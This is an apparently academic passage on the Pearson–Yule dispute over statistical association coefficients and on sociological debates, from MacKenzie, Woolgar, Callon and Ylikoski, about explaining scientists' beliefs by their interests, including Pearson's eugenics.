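Eye colour was a fairer test because it may well depend on the amount of pigment, and because the data had eight grades from light blue to black. With more than two grades, the scale can be cut in several places, and every cut should give roughly the same correlation if Pearson's assumption holds. Yule tried sixteen combinations of cuts on a table of pairs of brothers and got values from 0.24 to 0.52. Pearson had used only one cut, and reported 0.52. Yule estimated that the true correlation was a little under 0.28 for brothers, and about a third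 for parents and children, where Pearson had found about a half.

This was strong evidence against Pearson's use of the coefficient, but it did not establish all of Yule's figures. Yule got his estimates by treating the eight grades as equally spaced, which he admitted "sounds rash". Q was no steadier than Pearson's coefficient on the same table, ranging from 0.34 to 0.62. When Yule read the paper to the Royal Statistical Society, E. C. Snow pointed out that Pearson's coefficient did well on height. For six different cuts it had given values from 0.52 to 0.59, against a measured correlation of 0.52, while Q gave 0.64 to 0.71.

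The physician and statistician Major Greenwood, who had studied under Pearson, defended treating smallpox as a matter of degree. Doctors graded the disease by how thickly the rash covered the skin, and the numbers in each grade looked as if they might follow a bell curve. Vaccinations also varied in how well they took. Yule conceded that this hypothesis had some merit but still thought it unnecessary.

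Pearson and Heron replied in 1913 with an article of more than 150 pages, *On Theories of Association*. They described the dispute as a new version of the philosophical quarrel between nominalists and realists, and accused Yule of treating the names of classes as if they were real things. In a later edition of *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, Yule listed the article simply as a reply to his criticisms.

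### MacKenzie's chain from class to coefficient

MacKenzie began with Pearson's and Yule's different goals for statistics. Pearson wanted to measure the strength of heredity for every kind of trait and compare the results. He could correlate heights directly, but his data on eye colour and intelligence were in categories. He could not have used a Q of 0.7 to judge whether intelligence ran in families more strongly than height. He therefore had a cognitive interest in a coefficient that meant the same as an ordinary correlation, as the tetrachoric coefficient did if his assumptions held. There is good evidence for this link. Pearson wrote in 1900 that it was "a great advantage" for a coefficient to approximate the correlation of normal variables, and he later printed results of both kinds in the same tables.

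MacKenzie then links this goal to eugenics. In his 1903 Huxley Lecture, Pearson compared the inheritance of physical and mental traits, using teachers' ratings of brothers and sisters for mental qualities such as ability, temper and conscientiousness. He found correlations of about 0.5 for both kinds of trait. Since home life does not change the colour of a child's eyes, he reasoned that heredity must produce the physical resemblance, and that an equal mental resemblance must also come from heredity. If so, better schools could do little for a nation's intelligence, and only a change in who had children could raise it. Equal correlations can have different causes, so the reasoning is weak even if the figures are right. The argument depends on comparing the two sets of correlations, and Pearson needed the tetrachoric coefficient to put them on one scale.

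Pearson was clearly committed to eugenics. Nautilus' *How Eugenics Shaped Statistics* quotes him calling it "the directed and self-conscious evolution of the human race", and in 1911 he became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics. According to the biographical entry *Pearson, Karl*, he had returned from Germany as a young man, convinced of evolution and fervently socialist, and had begun to combine the two.

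MacKenzie's last link is between eugenics and the professional middle class, people such as doctors, scientists, lawyers and teachers who lived by their education rather than by land or capital. Eugenists ranked people by inherited mental ability and usually took success in the professions as a sign of it, which put professionals near the top. Most leaders of the Eugenics Education Society, founded in 1907, came from this class. Pearson, a barrister's son, also wanted a state run on expert advice, which would have given professionals more influence. MacKenzie argued that eugenics expressed the social interests of professionals. He also argued that for Pearson, his mentor Francis Galton and the later statistician R. A. Fisher, eugenics "did not merely motivate their statistical work but affected its content".

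MacKenzie contrasts Pearson with Yule, who worked on poor relief, vaccination and the ordinary problems of official statistics. He describes Yule as a conservative with little sympathy for eugenics. Yule had no programme that required every result to be comparable with a correlation between heights, so he could choose a coefficient to suit the problem. His 1912 paper fits this description. The property of Q he valued most was that it does not depend on the proportion of people vaccinated, which is what an official would want when comparing epidemics in different towns.

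Many of those who used Pearson's coefficient worked in his laboratories, and MacKenzie did not claim that all of them cared about eugenics. A junior researcher could use it because Pearson taught it, his colleagues expected it and his journal published the results. MacKenzie treated the coefficient as an institution of Pearson's school, which the school kept because its eugenic work required it. Pearson's interests would then explain what his staff did, even if they themselves wanted a salary or a degree. This makes the explanation more plausible, since it requires only one committed eugenist in the right position. But the explanation also becomes harder to test, because a researcher's indifference to eugenics no longer counts against it.

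### How much eugenics explains

Pearson presented the coefficient in 1900 with examples from horses, eye colour, vaccination and a treatment for diphtheria. His comparison of mental and physical traits came three years later. By then he had spent a decade on the statistics of evolution, at first largely on problems that his friend Weldon brought him from measurements of crabs and other animals. A biologist who wanted to compare the inheritance of coat colour with that of height could have used the coefficient in the same way, whatever he thought about human breeding. Eugenics may help to explain why Pearson defended the coefficient so stubbornly after 1903, but it is less certain that he needed eugenics to think of it.

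The historian Eileen Magnello has made the most direct objection to MacKenzie's account. From 1907 Pearson directed two laboratories at University College, his own biometric laboratory and a eugenics laboratory founded by Galton. *The Non-Correlation of Biometrics and Eugenics* (Magnello 1999) shows from Pearson's letters that he took on Galton's laboratory reluctantly, as a favour, and told Galton that he did not want to seem to be "carrying all things into the biometric vortex". He thought his biometric methods unsuited to many of Galton's problems. The eugenics laboratory mainly collected family pedigrees, including nearly 400 for albinism within its first weeks, and also used death rates of the kind that insurers calculate. Its staff used correlations in addition to these methods, choosing among several kinds according to the data. Magnello therefore rejects MacKenzie's view that researchers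 applied the tetrachoric coefficient "primarily in the eugenic field".

Magnello's evidence shows that Pearson's eugenics involved much more than correlation, and that he did not see all his statistics as serving eugenics. But we cannot infer from the arrangements of 1907 why he chose a coefficient in 1900. Having two laboratories did not keep the work separate either, since Heron, who attacked Yule in 1911 and wrote the 1913 reply with Pearson, was a research fellow in the eugenics laboratory. Magnello also describes a 1910 lecture in which Pearson compared correlations between siblings (0.43 to 0.65) with correlations between children's health and their home conditions (0.00 to 0.11). He concluded that environment had less than a fifth of the influence of heredity. The correlations for home conditions were not tetrachoric, but this is the kind of comparison that MacKenzie thought eugenics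 required.

Magnello also argues that the tetrachoric coefficient is valid only for continuous, normally distributed variables, and that many of Pearson's data did not meet these conditions. She infers that he would have used other methods for those data. Yet Yule's whole complaint was that Pearson had used the coefficient where the conditions failed. For example, Magnello writes that the eugenics laboratory used phi for true dichotomies such as vaccinated and unvaccinated, but in 1900 Pearson had used vaccination to illustrate the tetrachoric coefficient.

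Other historians have traced Pearson's statistics to his wider outlook. Bernard Norton, whose study of Pearson appeared in the same 1978 issue of *Social Studies of Science* as MacKenzie's article, gave more weight to his philosophy. Pearson held that science describes regularities in what people perceive and should not speculate about hidden causes. This helps explain why he valued correlation so highly, but it fits the quarrel with Yule badly, because Pearson assumed unobserved scales and Yule objected to "needless and unverifiable hypotheses". Theodore Porter's biography *Karl Pearson* (2004) presents statistics as part of a larger ambition to reform thought and character through scientific method. Someone with that ambition would want one method for every subject, so a general-purpose correlation would be attractive even apart from its use in eugenics.

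C. P. Sanger, who seconded the vote of thanks to Yule in 1912, offered a simpler explanation. Statistics had grown out of the study of measurement errors, in which the normal curve was standard, and mathematicians liked formulas that led to interesting mathematics. Sanger admitted to sharing this prejudice. He also thought Heron had misread Yule because he was so used to Pearson's coefficient. These are professional and cognitive interests, which, under Barnes's rule, the historian should examine before class or politics. They would also explain the use of Pearson's coefficient by people studying smallpox, for whom comparing mental and physical heredity was irrelevant. Yule had come to statistics from engineering and experimental physics, which may be one reason he did not share the mathematicians' attachment to the normal curve.

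Pearson also had a scientific reason for preferring continuous scales. He and Weldon held, against Bateson and the other Mendelians, that evolution works mainly on small, continuous differences. Yule had argued that this view was compatible with Mendel's theory. A historian might therefore explain the quarrel over association by the earlier one over inheritance. But Pearson was less rigid than this suggests. His own work on Mendel's theory in 1904 used a correlation that is equivalent to phi when there are only two categories. *On the Theory of Contingency and Its Relation to Association* (1904) introduced his measure for tables with many categories, which did not require the categories to lie on a scale. Technical arguments could evidently change minds even in Pearson's circle. Snow, whose work on inheritance Pearson had presented to the Royal Society, agreed in 1912 that phi was the right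 coefficient for truly separate categories, though he continued to reject Q's close relatives for continuous ones.

### Class, and a comparison of two men

The step from class to eugenics is the weakest in MacKenzie's argument. Class may explain why most supporters of eugenics were professionals, but most professionals were not active eugenists, and hardly any of them invented a statistical coefficient. In *Hereditary Genius*, a review of the 1981 book, the geneticist A. W. F. Edwards quotes MacKenzie's concession that Pearson was exceptional and that "all we have is an instance of a 'match' of beliefs and social interests". MacKenzie defended studying an exceptional man by arguing that a class may have a tendency towards certain beliefs that most of its members never show. That is reasonable, but one man whose beliefs suit his class is weak evidence for such a tendency.

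The comparison with Yule adds little, because he and Pearson differed in many ways besides their politics. Pearson ran a school with a research programme, while Yule for years supported himself partly by administrative work and taught statistics to mixed audiences. Both were professional men, so broad class categories cannot distinguish them. MacKenzie needed finer distinctions of family background and political outlook, and with only two people it is easy to find one that fits. A better test would compare more statisticians, recording each one's views on eugenics, training, research problems and choice of coefficient. Students of Pearson who rejected eugenics and worked elsewhere would be especially informative.

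The difficulty is plainer with Fisher, who was as committed a eugenist as Pearson and came from a similar class, but developed very different statistical methods. MacKenzie acknowledged that what was new in these methods generally needs another explanation. The geneticist Edwards argues that Fisher's science led him to eugenics, not the reverse, and concludes that MacKenzie's social theory is unnecessary because "where it is successful it is obvious". MacKenzie had also described Bateson as a romantic conservative who defended traditional Cambridge despite an unsuccessful career there, but Edwards points out that the university created a readership especially for Bateson in 1908 and then elected him to a new professorship. This correction doesn't affect the account of Pearson, but it shows how easily someone who infers a person's interests from their career can misjudge the career.

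Edwards's charge that the theory is obvious where it succeeds is harder to accept. It is fair only against the general claim that Galton's and Pearson's ideas reflected their backgrounds. Pearson's belief in eugenics was well known, but it was not well known that a eugenist comparing different kinds of trait would have a reason to prefer one formula for a two-by-two table to another. That point is the most valuable part of MacKenzie's study.

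In 1982 the sociologist Steven Yearley criticised the idea of "cognitive interest", which joins the two halves of MacKenzie's chain. He argued that writers on science used the term ambiguously, sometimes for the general human interest in predicting and controlling nature and sometimes for the particular goals of a social group. Only a particular goal can explain a disagreement, and only if there is evidence for it apart from the choice it is supposed to explain. If we know that Pearson wanted comparable measures only because he preferred the tetrachoric coefficient, the explanation is circular. MacKenzie, who published a reply to Yearley in 1984, could point to Pearson's lectures and tables as separate evidence of the goal. The evidence for the link from class to eugenics in Pearson's own case is not as good. Steve Woolgar made MacKenzie's article a main target when he argued that sociologists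 attribute interests to people instead of finding them.

Ylikoski recommends asking what alternative an explanation rules out. By this test, Pearson's wish to compare traits explains fairly well why he preferred the tetrachoric coefficient to Q. It explains less well why he kept applying it to eye colour after Yule had shown that the results depended on where the cut was made, since someone who wants sound comparisons should want to know if his numbers are unsound. To explain that, one may have to add his pride, his investment in a decade of published results, or his use of those results in public arguments about heredity. His class explains neither choice unless one already accepts the links between his class and those choices.

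### Two methods still in use

Statisticians have not settled the dispute. Psychologists use the tetrachoric coefficient and its extensions to analyse questionnaires, assuming that a yes or no answer reflects a position on a continuous scale. Geneticists make a similar assumption when they treat a disease as appearing in people whose underlying liability exceeds some threshold. Medical researchers more often report the odds ratio (OR), which is 6 in the invented table. It contains the same information as Q, because Q = (OR − 1)/(OR + 1). Phi is also common. Yarnold (2016), in *Novometric Statistical Analysis and the Pearson-Yule Debate*, still treats Pearson's continuous scales and Yule's separate categories as assumptions a researcher may choose between.

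The case mattered to the Edinburgh school because neither the tetrachoric coefficient nor Q was a mistake, yet two competent men fought over them for more than ten years. A historian who uses social causes only to explain mistakes could not explain this dispute. MacKenzie could ask what each man wanted from a coefficient without first deciding who was right. Pearson did make mistakes in applying the tetrachoric coefficient, and Yule caught many of them.

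## Woolgar's critique: are interests found or attributed?

In 1981, the sociologist Steve Woolgar criticized interest explanations in *Social Studies of Science*, the journal that had published MacKenzie's article on Pearson and Yule. MacKenzie and Barnes replied in the next issue, and Woolgar answered them both. He had recently written *Laboratory Life* (1979) with Bruno Latour, who had spent almost two years observing scientists in a Californian laboratory. Woolgar drew on ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded to study how people make sense of one another's conduct. If a juror calls a witness biased, an ethnomethodologist studies how the juror convinces the others and leaves aside whether the witness is biased.

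Woolgar took the same attitude to sociologists in *Interests and Explanation in the Social Study of Science*. He argued that nobody observes an interest. A historian constructs it from conduct, which she knows mostly through old papers and letters, and often from the same conduct she means to explain. Since she could construct a suitable interest for almost anything a scientist did, finding one that fits tells her little. Scientists also constantly attribute interests to each other as moves in their disputes, and a sociologist who announces what their real interests were has joined the dispute. Woolgar concluded that sociologists should study interest attribution, the act of saying that a person or group has an interest and acted on it, and stop practising it themselves.

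### Whether anyone has to see an interest

In his reply, *Interests, Positivism and History*, MacKenzie thought that Woolgar was implicitly holding historians to the positivist standard that science should confine itself to what people can observe. Historians could explain very little if they accepted it. Nobody could see William Hamilton's wish to become a professor, for example, but he competed for two Edinburgh chairs, so it is reasonable to conclude that he wanted one. Like any other historical hypothesis, this conclusion could be wrong, and a letter in which Hamilton complained that his friends had pushed him into applying would count against it.

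Ylikoski adds that a historian should distinguish between what is in a person's interest, what the person believes about it, and what he says about it in public, and he thinks Woolgar confused the three. A researcher may describe his motives differently to different audiences while his situation, and so his interest, stays the same. Historians therefore can't replace the study of interests with the study of how people talk about them.

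But Ylikoski also holds that an interest can explain what someone does only if the person is aware of it, and here Woolgar has a point. A historian may be able to establish a person's situation from public records, but has to interpret the person's letters, remarks and choices to find out whether he knew what he stood to gain, and two historians may interpret them differently.

### Evidence from the conduct itself

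The charge of circularity is more serious, though an explanation can be good even when its only evidence is the thing it explains. Someone who finds fresh footprints in the snow explains them by a passer-by, and may have no other evidence that anyone passed. Philosophers call such explanations self-evidencing. This one is good because hardly anything except a walker makes footprints. But a scientist can prefer a theory or a method for many reasons. Pearson might have preferred the tetrachoric coefficient because of eugenics, because he liked the mathematics of the normal curve, or because he had invented it. A historian cannot tell which from his preference alone.

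One can test for circularity by imagining that the person had chosen differently. If Pearson had adopted Yule's Q in 1900, his lectures would still show that he was a eugenist. In an interview (Schyfter and MacKenzie 2018), MacKenzie recalled learning early in his doctoral research that Galton, Pearson and Fisher had all been eugenists, a fact anyone can establish without looking at a statistical table.

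Even good evidence that Pearson had a goal does not show that he acted on it in this case. If he had adopted Q, a historian could have written that it suited eugenists because they needed to process thousands of family records quickly and a clerk could calculate Q in a minute. The same interest would then explain the opposite choice, which is the kind of flexibility Woolgar complained about.

Ylikoski points out that when several interests favour the same action, the action cannot show which of them mattered. The historian needs to know what other interests the person had and what he did when they conflicted. After 1900 Pearson's eugenics and his reputation both gave him reason to defend the tetrachoric coefficient, so his defence of it doesn't show which one mattered. But Q was more convenient. Pearson's willingness to put up with the slow calculation of the tetrachoric coefficient is some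 evidence that he cared more about comparing different traits than about saving labour, though not that he cared about comparison for the sake of eugenics.

### How a case study persuades

Woolgar tested his argument on MacKenzie's article on statistics, and so did Steven Yearley the following year. According to Potter (1983), in *Speaking and Writing Science*, they chose it because it was sophisticated and well documented, and because supporters of interest explanations admired it. Potter, then a doctoral student at York, applied several of their points to another admired study, in which Brian Wynne explained a theory of Victorian physics. Barnes had recommended Wynne's study as a model.

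Wynne wrote about a group of Cambridge physicists who came to think that the ether was more fundamental than matter and gave the physical world its unity. He connected this theory with their social outlook. They valued an organic, spiritually united society and opposed the secular and individualist ideas that were spreading with the industrial middle class. An invisible medium that held everything together suited them as an image of society, and they could also use it to argue against materialists.

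Potter noticed that Wynne set out to trace causal connections between the physicists' social circumstances and their science, but that his detailed account was looser and treated ideas as weapons that people pick up and interpret as the occasion requires. If different people can use the same idea for different purposes, a person's social position doesn't produce his theory in any simple way. Potter found the same shift in MacKenzie. The shift need not be a fault, since social circumstances can have effects through the way people understand them, and Barnes had never claimed that interests determine beliefs. It misleads readers only if they accept the looser account and end up believing the stronger causal claim.

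Wynne also had to persuade his readers that technical considerations could not explain the theory, so he pointed out that other physicists had thought it unnecessary. But the Cambridge physicists did give technical reasons. One defended the ether for its simplicity, and wrote that physicists might as well abolish it if it ever needed a structure as complex as that of matter. Potter objects that Wynne adopted the critics' verdict on the theory and then supplied a social cause for the mistake, which the Edinburgh school's own rule of symmetry was supposed to prevent. MacKenzie has a better case, because four counts in a table do not determine which coefficient a statistician should use, and one can show this without siding with Pearson or Yule.

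Potter's third complaint is about "homogenising devices", labels that make a group seem more united than it was. Wynne documented the Cambridge outlook from the writings of four men, none of them physicists, including the historian F. W. Maitland and the philosopher Henry Sidgwick. He assumed that the physicists agreed with them because they had studied or worked at Cambridge, even if they had since left. Yet he himself mentioned that there were also materialists at Cambridge. The label "professional middle class" has a similar effect in MacKenzie's article, since most professionals were not active eugenists.

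The ambiguity Yearley complained of in "cognitive interest" may also make these studies more persuasive than they should be. Barnes drew partly on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that certain interests, such as the interest in predicting and controlling nature, underlie whole kinds of knowledge. A reader who agrees with this general claim may too readily accept that a particular theory served a particular class. Yearley's objection is easier to meet than Woolgar's because historians can answer it by being more specific about interests, without abandoning them.

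### "Interest dopes" and the trouble with explanation

Woolgar also complained that sociologists used interests as "unmoved movers", which explain everything else while remaining unexplained, and that they turned scientists into "interest dopes". The second phrase was a play on Garfinkel, who had mocked sociologists for portraying people as cultural dopes who merely act out the rules of their society. An interest dope likewise acts out his interests without thinking about what they are or whether to pursue them.

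Ylikoski answers that every explanation has to take something as given, and that a historian can always go on to explain what she previously took as given. After explaining Pearson's choice of coefficient by his eugenics, she can ask how he became a eugenist. Interest explanations also don't require people to be dopes. They work only if people know something about their situation and reason about how to get what they want. They are compatible with people changing their goals and with others influencing which goals they adopt. Woolgar's insult is still fair when a historian writes as if people's class determined what they thought.

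Barnes called his reply *On the 'Hows' and 'Whys' of Cultural Change*, and "how" and "why" questions do need different answers. An ethnomethodologist could describe in detail how Yule presented his case to the Royal Statistical Society in 1912 and how Greenwood and Snow answered him. Even a completely accurate description might not explain why Pearson's laboratory kept the tetrachoric coefficient while Yule rejected it. Explaining that requires comparing the two sides and looking for a difference that influenced their choices.

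Ylikoski thinks that Woolgar was really objecting to explanation itself and used interests only as an example. A historian who says that Yule distrusted Pearson's coefficient because it gave inconsistent results for eye colour is attributing a belief to him. Nobody can observe that belief, any more than an interest, and she has inferred it from the paper she wants to explain. If Woolgar's objections rule out explaining Pearson by his interests, they also rule out explaining Yule by the evidence. They apply to Woolgar's own analysis too. When he shows how a passage by MacKenzie makes an interest look like a discovery, he is saying what the passage does for its author, which is very close to attributing an aim.

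In his reply, *Critique and criticism*, Woolgar (1981) distinguished between reading his argument as criticism and reading it as critique. A critic finds faults in a study and implies that a more careful author could have avoided them. Woolgar said he was engaged in critique, an examination of what people take for granted whenever they explain anything. On this reading, he did not have to show that MacKenzie was wrong about Pearson or offer a better explanation, and he could accept that his own writing was open to the same examination. But this defence makes his argument less useful to anyone who doubts a particular interest explanation. If all explanations share the problem, the problem is no reason to prefer one that cites evidence to one that cites interests, or to reject MacKenzie's account of Pearson while accepting someone else's.

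### Persuading people what their interests are

In *On Interests and their Transformation* (1982), Michel Callon and John Law agreed with Woolgar that sociologists should not treat interests as fixed background causes, but they focused more on how people influence one another than on how sociologists write. Someone who needs allies tries to work out what those people want and to change it, by persuading them that their interests depend on her project. Callon and Law called this enrolment. On this view, the interests a sociologist finds are partly the result of earlier attempts at enrolment, and they last only as long as the people involved accept them.

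Callon's best-known example is about three marine researchers who wanted to restock the scallops in the bay of St Brieuc in Brittany in the 1970s, using a method they had seen in Japan. They needed the local fishermen to leave the young scallops alone. They told them that restocking was in the fishermen's long-term interest and depended on the research, and the fishermen's representatives agreed. Later some of the fishermen fished the protected scallops anyway.

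In *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, Callon treats the researchers' claims about what fishermen wanted as claims that could turn out to be wrong, just like their claims about what scallops do. He also says that sociologists have argued since their discipline began about whether to explain society by classes and interests or by norms and institutions, and that they agree even less often than the scientists they study. It would therefore be odd for a sociologist to question everything in natural science but exempt sociology.

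Enrolment fills a gap in some of the older case studies. Edinburgh's merchants did not automatically have an interest in phrenology. Combe had to convince them that a science of the skull would help them judge clerks, bring up children and argue for reform, and those he never reached had no such reason to join his society. But the scallop case shows that persuasion has limits. The fishermen needed an income before the researchers arrived, and still needed one after their representatives had accepted the plan. When the immediate catch conflicted with the promised future one, some chose the immediate one. Their interest in an income explains this choice, and the explanation relies on the kind of conflict between interests that Ylikoski recommends looking for.

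### How scientists explain one another

Sociologists who followed Woolgar's advice to study attributions got good results. In *Opening Pandora's Box*, Gilbert and Mulkay (1984) examined how biochemists talked about a long dispute over how cells make ATP, the molecule that supplies most of their energy. A scientist they call Spencer (all the scientists' names in the book are invented) had proposed that protons accumulate on one side of a membrane and drive the production of ATP as they flow back. Others believed that the energy passed through a chemical intermediate.

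The chapter *Accounting for error* examines passages in which a biochemist identified a view as mistaken and explained why somebody held it. There were 65 such accounts in 34 interviews. In 60 of them, the speaker treated the view he considered correct, usually his own, as what the experiments had shown, and explained the mistaken view by something about the people who held it. Speakers said their opponents were dogmatic, had strong personalities, had built careers on the old theory, or were afraid of losing status. Supporters and critics of Spencer's theory talked in the same way. One supporter said that he "had no axe to grind", and that others found it hard to change because they had so much invested in their publications.

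Two supporters said that Gowan, a leading opponent, had never understood Spencer's theory, because he disliked it or was too attached to his own models to make the effort. Gowan said that Spencer had set out the theory in unrefereed, privately issued grey books, and that enthusiastic students had then surrounded it with "an aura of fact". Other colleagues described Gowan as scrupulous and hard-working. He had also produced experimental results that Spencer's supporters found difficult to explain, which would have been hard to do without understanding the theory.

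The same scientist could also change his explanation to suit the point he was making. Wisbech, a chemist with a theory similar to Spencer's, first stressed the differences and said Spencer was "an extremely naive man" who did not understand the chemistry. Minutes later, when discussing what the two theories had in common, he said that Spencer's experiments had shown the basic ideas were right, and that Spencer's opponents had resisted them because they feared for their status.

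Another biochemist, Roberts, had two explanations ready for an unresolved argument about how many protons cross the membrane for each molecule of ATP. Either Spencer was right and his opponents had rushed into experiments without enough care, or he was wrong and his intuition had misled him. Roberts could not say which scientists had been influenced by something other than evidence until he knew who was right. A historian who follows Bloor's rule of symmetry would explain the scientists' beliefs without waiting for that verdict.

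Gilbert and Mulkay concluded that sociologists cannot use such accounts as evidence of why scientists believed what they did. If all the accounts were true, nearly everyone in the field, including every major contributor, was incompetent or prejudiced. That is a good reason not to take any of them on trust, but some are still useful because they contain claims that a historian can check. She can find out whether referees saw the grey books, and what Gowan had published before Spencer's theory appeared. A remark that Gowan was stubborn is much harder to check.

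The figure of 60 out of 65 also has limits. The accounts come from interviews in which biochemists mostly looked back on the dispute. Gilbert and Mulkay were cautious about how often scientists talk like this among themselves, although they found the same pattern in a letter and a historical article. They also selected passages in which somebody was explaining a mistake. When scientists regard a question as open, they may say that the data are insufficient and that both sides have reasonable arguments. Ylikoski thinks it is an exaggeration to say that scientists always explain disagreement asymmetrically. One biochemist Gilbert and Mulkay interviewed admitted that his side and Spencer's each believed the other was emotionally involved, but even he added that he could not see how Spencer could reject his experiments.

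Many of these attributions are used to discredit a claim as well as to explain a disagreement. Ylikoski speaks of an exposing stance when someone cites an opponent's interests for this purpose. Even if a sociologist intends no accusation, one side of a dispute may quote her against the other. AI companies and their critics accuse each other in this way. Later researchers have studied "interest management", their term for how people try to avoid such accusations. For example, *Scholarly Communication, the Information Chain and Technology* applied the idea to interviews from the late 1990s and also examined how speakers used pronouns to refer to themselves.

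Sociologists' own claims can also be explained by their interests. MacKenzie told Schyfter that he first encountered the Science Studies Unit through meetings on social responsibility in science, which he attended "Because I was a radical". A statistician who disliked his work could say that a radical had obvious reasons to find eugenics behind a respectable formula. That might well help to explain why MacKenzie chose the subject, but the statistician would still have to read Pearson's lectures and tables to find out whether MacKenzie was right about him.

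## What a sound interest explanation needs, and what it implies about truth

To check an explanation like MacKenzie's, we have to know exactly which question it answers. Ylikoski illustrates this with an old joke. A prison priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and Sutton replied, "Well, that's where the money is." The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks and not petrol stations.

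Ylikoski holds that every causal explanation answers a question of the form "why this and not that?" He calls the alternative the contrast. Once the contrast is fixed, anyone who offers an interest explanation has to defend two further claims. The first is the counterfactual claim that the belief or the work would have been different without the interest. The second is an account of how the interest had its effect, which Ylikoski calls the mechanism.

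### Contrast, counterfactual and mechanism

A cause can explain why a person differs from some people but not why he differs from others. Paresis, for example, is a late form of syphilis. Only people with untreated syphilis get it, and most of them never do. If John has paresis and his brother never had syphilis, John's syphilis explains why he has paresis and his brother does not. It does not explain why John has paresis when most other people with untreated syphilis do not. Similarly, class does not explain why particular Edinburgh merchants took up phrenology when others of their class did not.

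People often choose a contrast without noticing. They may compare a case with what usually happens, with the same case at an earlier time, or with what they think ought to have happened. Someone who asks why so many engineers ignore the danger of AI is comparing them with people who judge correctly, and has already decided which judgement is correct. So has someone who asks why so many clever people have fallen for a doomsday story. A historian who follows Bloor's rule of symmetry would ask both why some people expect a catastrophe and why others don't.

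As Ylikoski states MacKenzie's counterfactual, if Pearson had not been committed to eugenics, he would not have chosen the same research topics, and so would not have developed the same statistical methods. Ylikoski also defends the Leibniz principle, which says that if a factor explains one outcome, it cannot explain an incompatible outcome in a similar case. Suppose a critic says that dependence on grants leads one scientist to exaggerate a danger and another to play it down. The critic has explained neither view until he finds a difference between the grants or between the scientists.

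A counterfactual can be true and still mislead us about causes. If the light from distant stars were not shifted towards red, we could conclude that the universe was not expanding, but the red shift does not cause the expansion. Similarly, a person's job may be a result of her beliefs. If she did not work for a campaign group, we might conclude that she did not share its views, but she may have joined because she already held them.

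A cause can also be at work when removing it would not have changed the outcome. In a standard philosophical example, a man sets out across a desert with a can of water. One enemy has poisoned the water, and another, unaware of the poison, makes a hole in the can. The water runs out before the man drinks any, and he dies of thirst. The hole killed him, although without it he would have died of the poison. Similarly, a scientist may defend a theory to protect her reputation when the evidence alone would have led her to defend it anyway. To find out whether her reputation or the evidence led her to defend it, a historian has to know how she actually made her decision.

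For this reason Ylikoski requires an interest explanation to include a mechanism. A historian may know the mechanism only in outline, but has to know something definite about it. Saying that a class adopts the ideas that suit it, without explaining how the ideas reach its members or why they keep them, is not much better than saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, as a doctor does in Molière's play.

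### Reasoning towards a goal

The simplest mechanism is practical reasoning. A person has a goal, knows something about her situation, and chooses what seems likely to work. Distant goals are hard to reason about, so people break them into smaller ones and concentrate on those. On MacKenzie's account, Pearson's search for comparable coefficients was one of these smaller goals within his eugenics. He did not need to think about eugenics while working on a coefficient, so a technical paper that does not mention it is weak evidence against the interest explanation.

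Reasoning of this sort can produce results that nobody intended. In the 1970s the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, who later studied the biochemists with Mulkay, examined researchers who tracked meteors by radar. They generally avoided problems that another group was already working on, because repeating somebody's result earned little credit and the established group had a head start. New topics often went to research students, who had less to lose by leaving the old ones. As a result, the field spread over many problems with little open competition, though each group was only looking after its own prospects.

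An interest can also keep a habit in place without having started it. The philosopher Philip Pettit compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between two rows of posts. The ball may never touch the posts, but they would push it back if something knocked it off course. A researcher may use a method for years simply because she learned it as a student, and think about her career only when a journal rejects her papers or her colleagues start to do noticeably better. Her interest then explains why the habit would survive a challenge. Ylikoski adds that this kind of explanation does not work for choices in new situations, where an interest explains a choice only if it enters into the person's reasoning.

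### Filtering

Interests can influence a field without changing anyone's mind. One way is filtering, in which funders, employers or circumstances determine which work or which people remain in the field. In deliberate filtering, those who control money or jobs choose work that serves their goals. The people who do the work need not share these goals, and may only want a salary or an interesting problem.

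MacKenzie's claim about Pearson's laboratories is an explanation of this kind. According to Ylikoski, it depends on three claims: that no other institution in Britain worked on statistical theory at the time, that the laboratories' leaders were committed eugenists, and that these leaders used their control over the staff to advance eugenics. Magnello's evidence counts mainly against the third.

The philosopher Ian Hacking extended the idea to military funding of physics. Armed forces paid for research that might lead to weapons, and physicists took the money for their own purposes. Hacking suggested that, without either side intending it, the money also influenced which questions about nature physicists now regard as possible research topics. Ylikoski accepts this as a legitimate form of explanation but finds the contrast unclear, because it is hard to say what physics would have been like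 without the military money.

Selection can happen without anyone choosing. In economists' standard theory of the firm, competition drives out companies that make too little profit, so those that remain behave as if they were maximising profit, whatever their managers want. MacKenzie explains in the same way why British eugenists came mostly from the professional middle class. Professionals had the education needed to develop eugenic ideas, and years of examinations had accustomed them to ranking people by ability. As they developed eugenics, it came to suit them better, and already having supporters gave it an advantage over ideologies that nobody had worked out. Professionals did not collectively decide to adopt eugenics, and MacKenzie did not think that each of them had calculated its benefits.

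Ylikoski considers this explanation weak. MacKenzie did not say which rival ideologies eugenics had beaten, so its success may have been partly luck. The political philosopher Jon Elster complained more broadly that social scientists who explain a practice by its benefits usually assume, rather than show, that the benefits help keep the practice going.

The strength of the filter matters too. In their work on rational choice theory, Debra Satz and John Ferejohn compared political parties with voters. Competition makes parties behave alike, because a party that does not try to win votes loses office and cannot reward its supporters. Voters face no comparable pressure, since a single vote hardly ever affects the life of the person who casts it. Anyone who says that a profession filters out an opinion should therefore be able to show that people who express it lose posts, money or readers.

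### Belief, acceptance and choice of topic

Interests rarely cause private beliefs directly, because belief is involuntary. They can influence beliefs indirectly by affecting what evidence a person encounters, and Ylikoski describes two other indirect routes. A person can deliberately try to become someone who believes a claim, for instance by spending time with believers, or may slip into wishful thinking. As far as Ylikoski knows, sociologists of science have used neither of these two routes in their explanations.

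Public acceptance of a claim is voluntary, so it is easier to explain by interests than private belief is. Even organisations, which have no private beliefs, can publicly accept a claim.

Choosing a topic commits a researcher to even less. The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, or treating it as true, from pursuing it, or only working on it. A grant for research on a danger may explain why someone studies it without explaining why she thinks the danger is large.

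Serving an interest is also different from pursuing it. Suppose an epidemiologist warns of a pandemic, and the government doubles her institute's budget. Her warning served her interest, but that interest explains the warning only if she gave it partly to get the money. By contrast, an explanation by filtering requires only that the work serve the interests of those who select it. If the government funds institutes that give warnings and closes those that don't, its choices can explain why so many surviving institutes give warnings, even if every epidemiologist in them is indifferent to money.

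### Too many theories for one interest

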